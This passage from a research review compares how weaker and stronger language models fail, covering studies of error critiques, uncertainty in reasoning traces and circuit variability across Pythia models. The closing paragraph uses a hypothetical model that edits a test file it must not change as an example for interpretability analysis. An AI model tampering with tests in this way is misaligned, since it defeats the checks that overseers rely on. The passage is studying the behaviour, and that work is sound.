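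Wu and colleagues also used the small models' mistakes to help a large Qwen model. Before each problem, they showed it examples of mistakes with written critiques. It solved 59.2% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, when the critiques addressed the small models' most common mistakes, and 53.1% when the critiques were chosen at random. Knowing which kinds of mistake weaker models made therefore helped improve a stronger one, which a correlation between labels could not show.

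Even so, failures with the same label can have different mechanisms. Wu and colleagues suggest that shared design and training explain the similarity, but they describe this as a plausible explanation, not a complete account of the mechanism. The large models also failed often. With ordinary worked examples in the prompt, the 72-billion-parameter model got about a fifth of the MATH problems wrong. So the study doesn't show whether the mix of failures would stay the same if failures became a hundred times rarer.

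### Early commitment and lasting uncertainty

Researchers can look for signs of a mechanism in the probabilities a model assigns to each token. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, measured how uncertain a model was at each point in its written reasoning. They trained a simple predictor to recognise failed runs from the first 128 tokens, from longer openings, and from the whole text.

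Researchers call the pattern committed failure if the opening of a model's text predicts failure better than the whole text does. They interpret this to mean that the model settled on a wrong approach early and the later text added only noise. If the whole text predicts failure best, they call the pattern persistent uncertainty, because the model seems to remain unsure throughout. The distinction matters for repairs because majority voting may not help a model that has committed to a wrong approach.

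Of 23 combinations of model and problem set, 14 showed committed failure and nine showed persistent uncertainty. Thoria and colleagues report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23, but the 14 committed combinations were bound to fit, because they labelled a combination "committed" only if some opening predicted failure better than the whole text. The average advantage of the opening was also small, at 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1.

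Results for the Qwen models suggest that the pattern of failure can change with size. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the smallest model showed committed failure, while two larger ones showed persistent uncertainty. On competition mathematics and programming, the smallest and largest models showed the same pattern as each other. The differences were often too small to rule out chance, so they are a reason to check for a change of mechanism but not evidence that one occurred.

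The method doesn't work when failures are rare. Twelve of the 32 combinations in the main grid are blank, and Thoria and colleagues explain six of them.

| Reason for leaving the combination out | Number |
|---|---|
| The model failed too rarely (1.1% and 14.6%) | 2 |
| The model failed too often (63.4%) | 1 |
| Too few usable records, or none | 3 |

The method needs failure rates of roughly 15% to 60%, so it can compare models only on tasks that both often fail, and it can't show what happens to a mechanism as the stronger model's failures become rare. In the most extreme case without a result, a mid-sized Qwen model failed only about 15 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Four of the other six missing results are also for larger models on that problem set, where failures are probably just as rare.

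### One task, several circuits

A more direct approach is to compare the internal connections, or circuits, that two models use for the same task. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that Tigges and colleagues (2024) found consistent circuits across different sizes of Pythia, a family of small language models. The models had to name the person who receives something, much as in the earlier sentences about keys.

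However, a circuit can look different even when the mechanism is the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a simple copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and has to continue with D. They searched for circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using four groups of words, from rare to common, and a mixture of words. They ran each search three times, producing 75 circuits.

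The circuits for rare words were larger than those for common words and contained different connections, but the models seemed to copy both kinds of word by the same mechanism. Connections found with one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When the researchers swapped internal activations between runs with rare and common words, the models could use either set.

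Repeating the search with the same group of words also produced different circuits that did the same job. A network often has several routes that can carry the same information, and each search keeps only some of them. Méloux and colleagues had shown that circuits change with the sample of inputs. The repeated searches suggest that some of that change doesn't affect what the circuit computes.

To check whether their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised pair, depending on a cue. Using the same procedure, they found differences in both the connections and the computation. For copying, they can't rule out very small differences, or differences in how features within a component behave.

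A weaker and a stronger model may share a mechanism for a task even if a search finds different circuits in them, because two searches of the same model can also find different circuits. Researchers should therefore run the search several times in each model and check whether the circuits differ more between models than between repeated searches of one model. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest keeping only the connections that appear in most searches.

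A successful transfer test can also be misleading, because a circuit could seem to work in new conditions when the test has left other connections in place. Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection from its components, including those the search discarded. This raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by as much as 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the chosen connections.

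These circuits explain how models succeed, and their failures may involve something else. Suppose the weaker and stronger models use the same connections to recognise a test file they must not change. The weaker model might edit the file because those connections sometimes don't respond. In the stronger model, they might respond but another part of the network overrides them. To find out, researchers would have to strengthen the signal from those connections in failed runs of both models. If that prevented the edit only in the weaker model, the failures would have different causes even though the models share a circuit.
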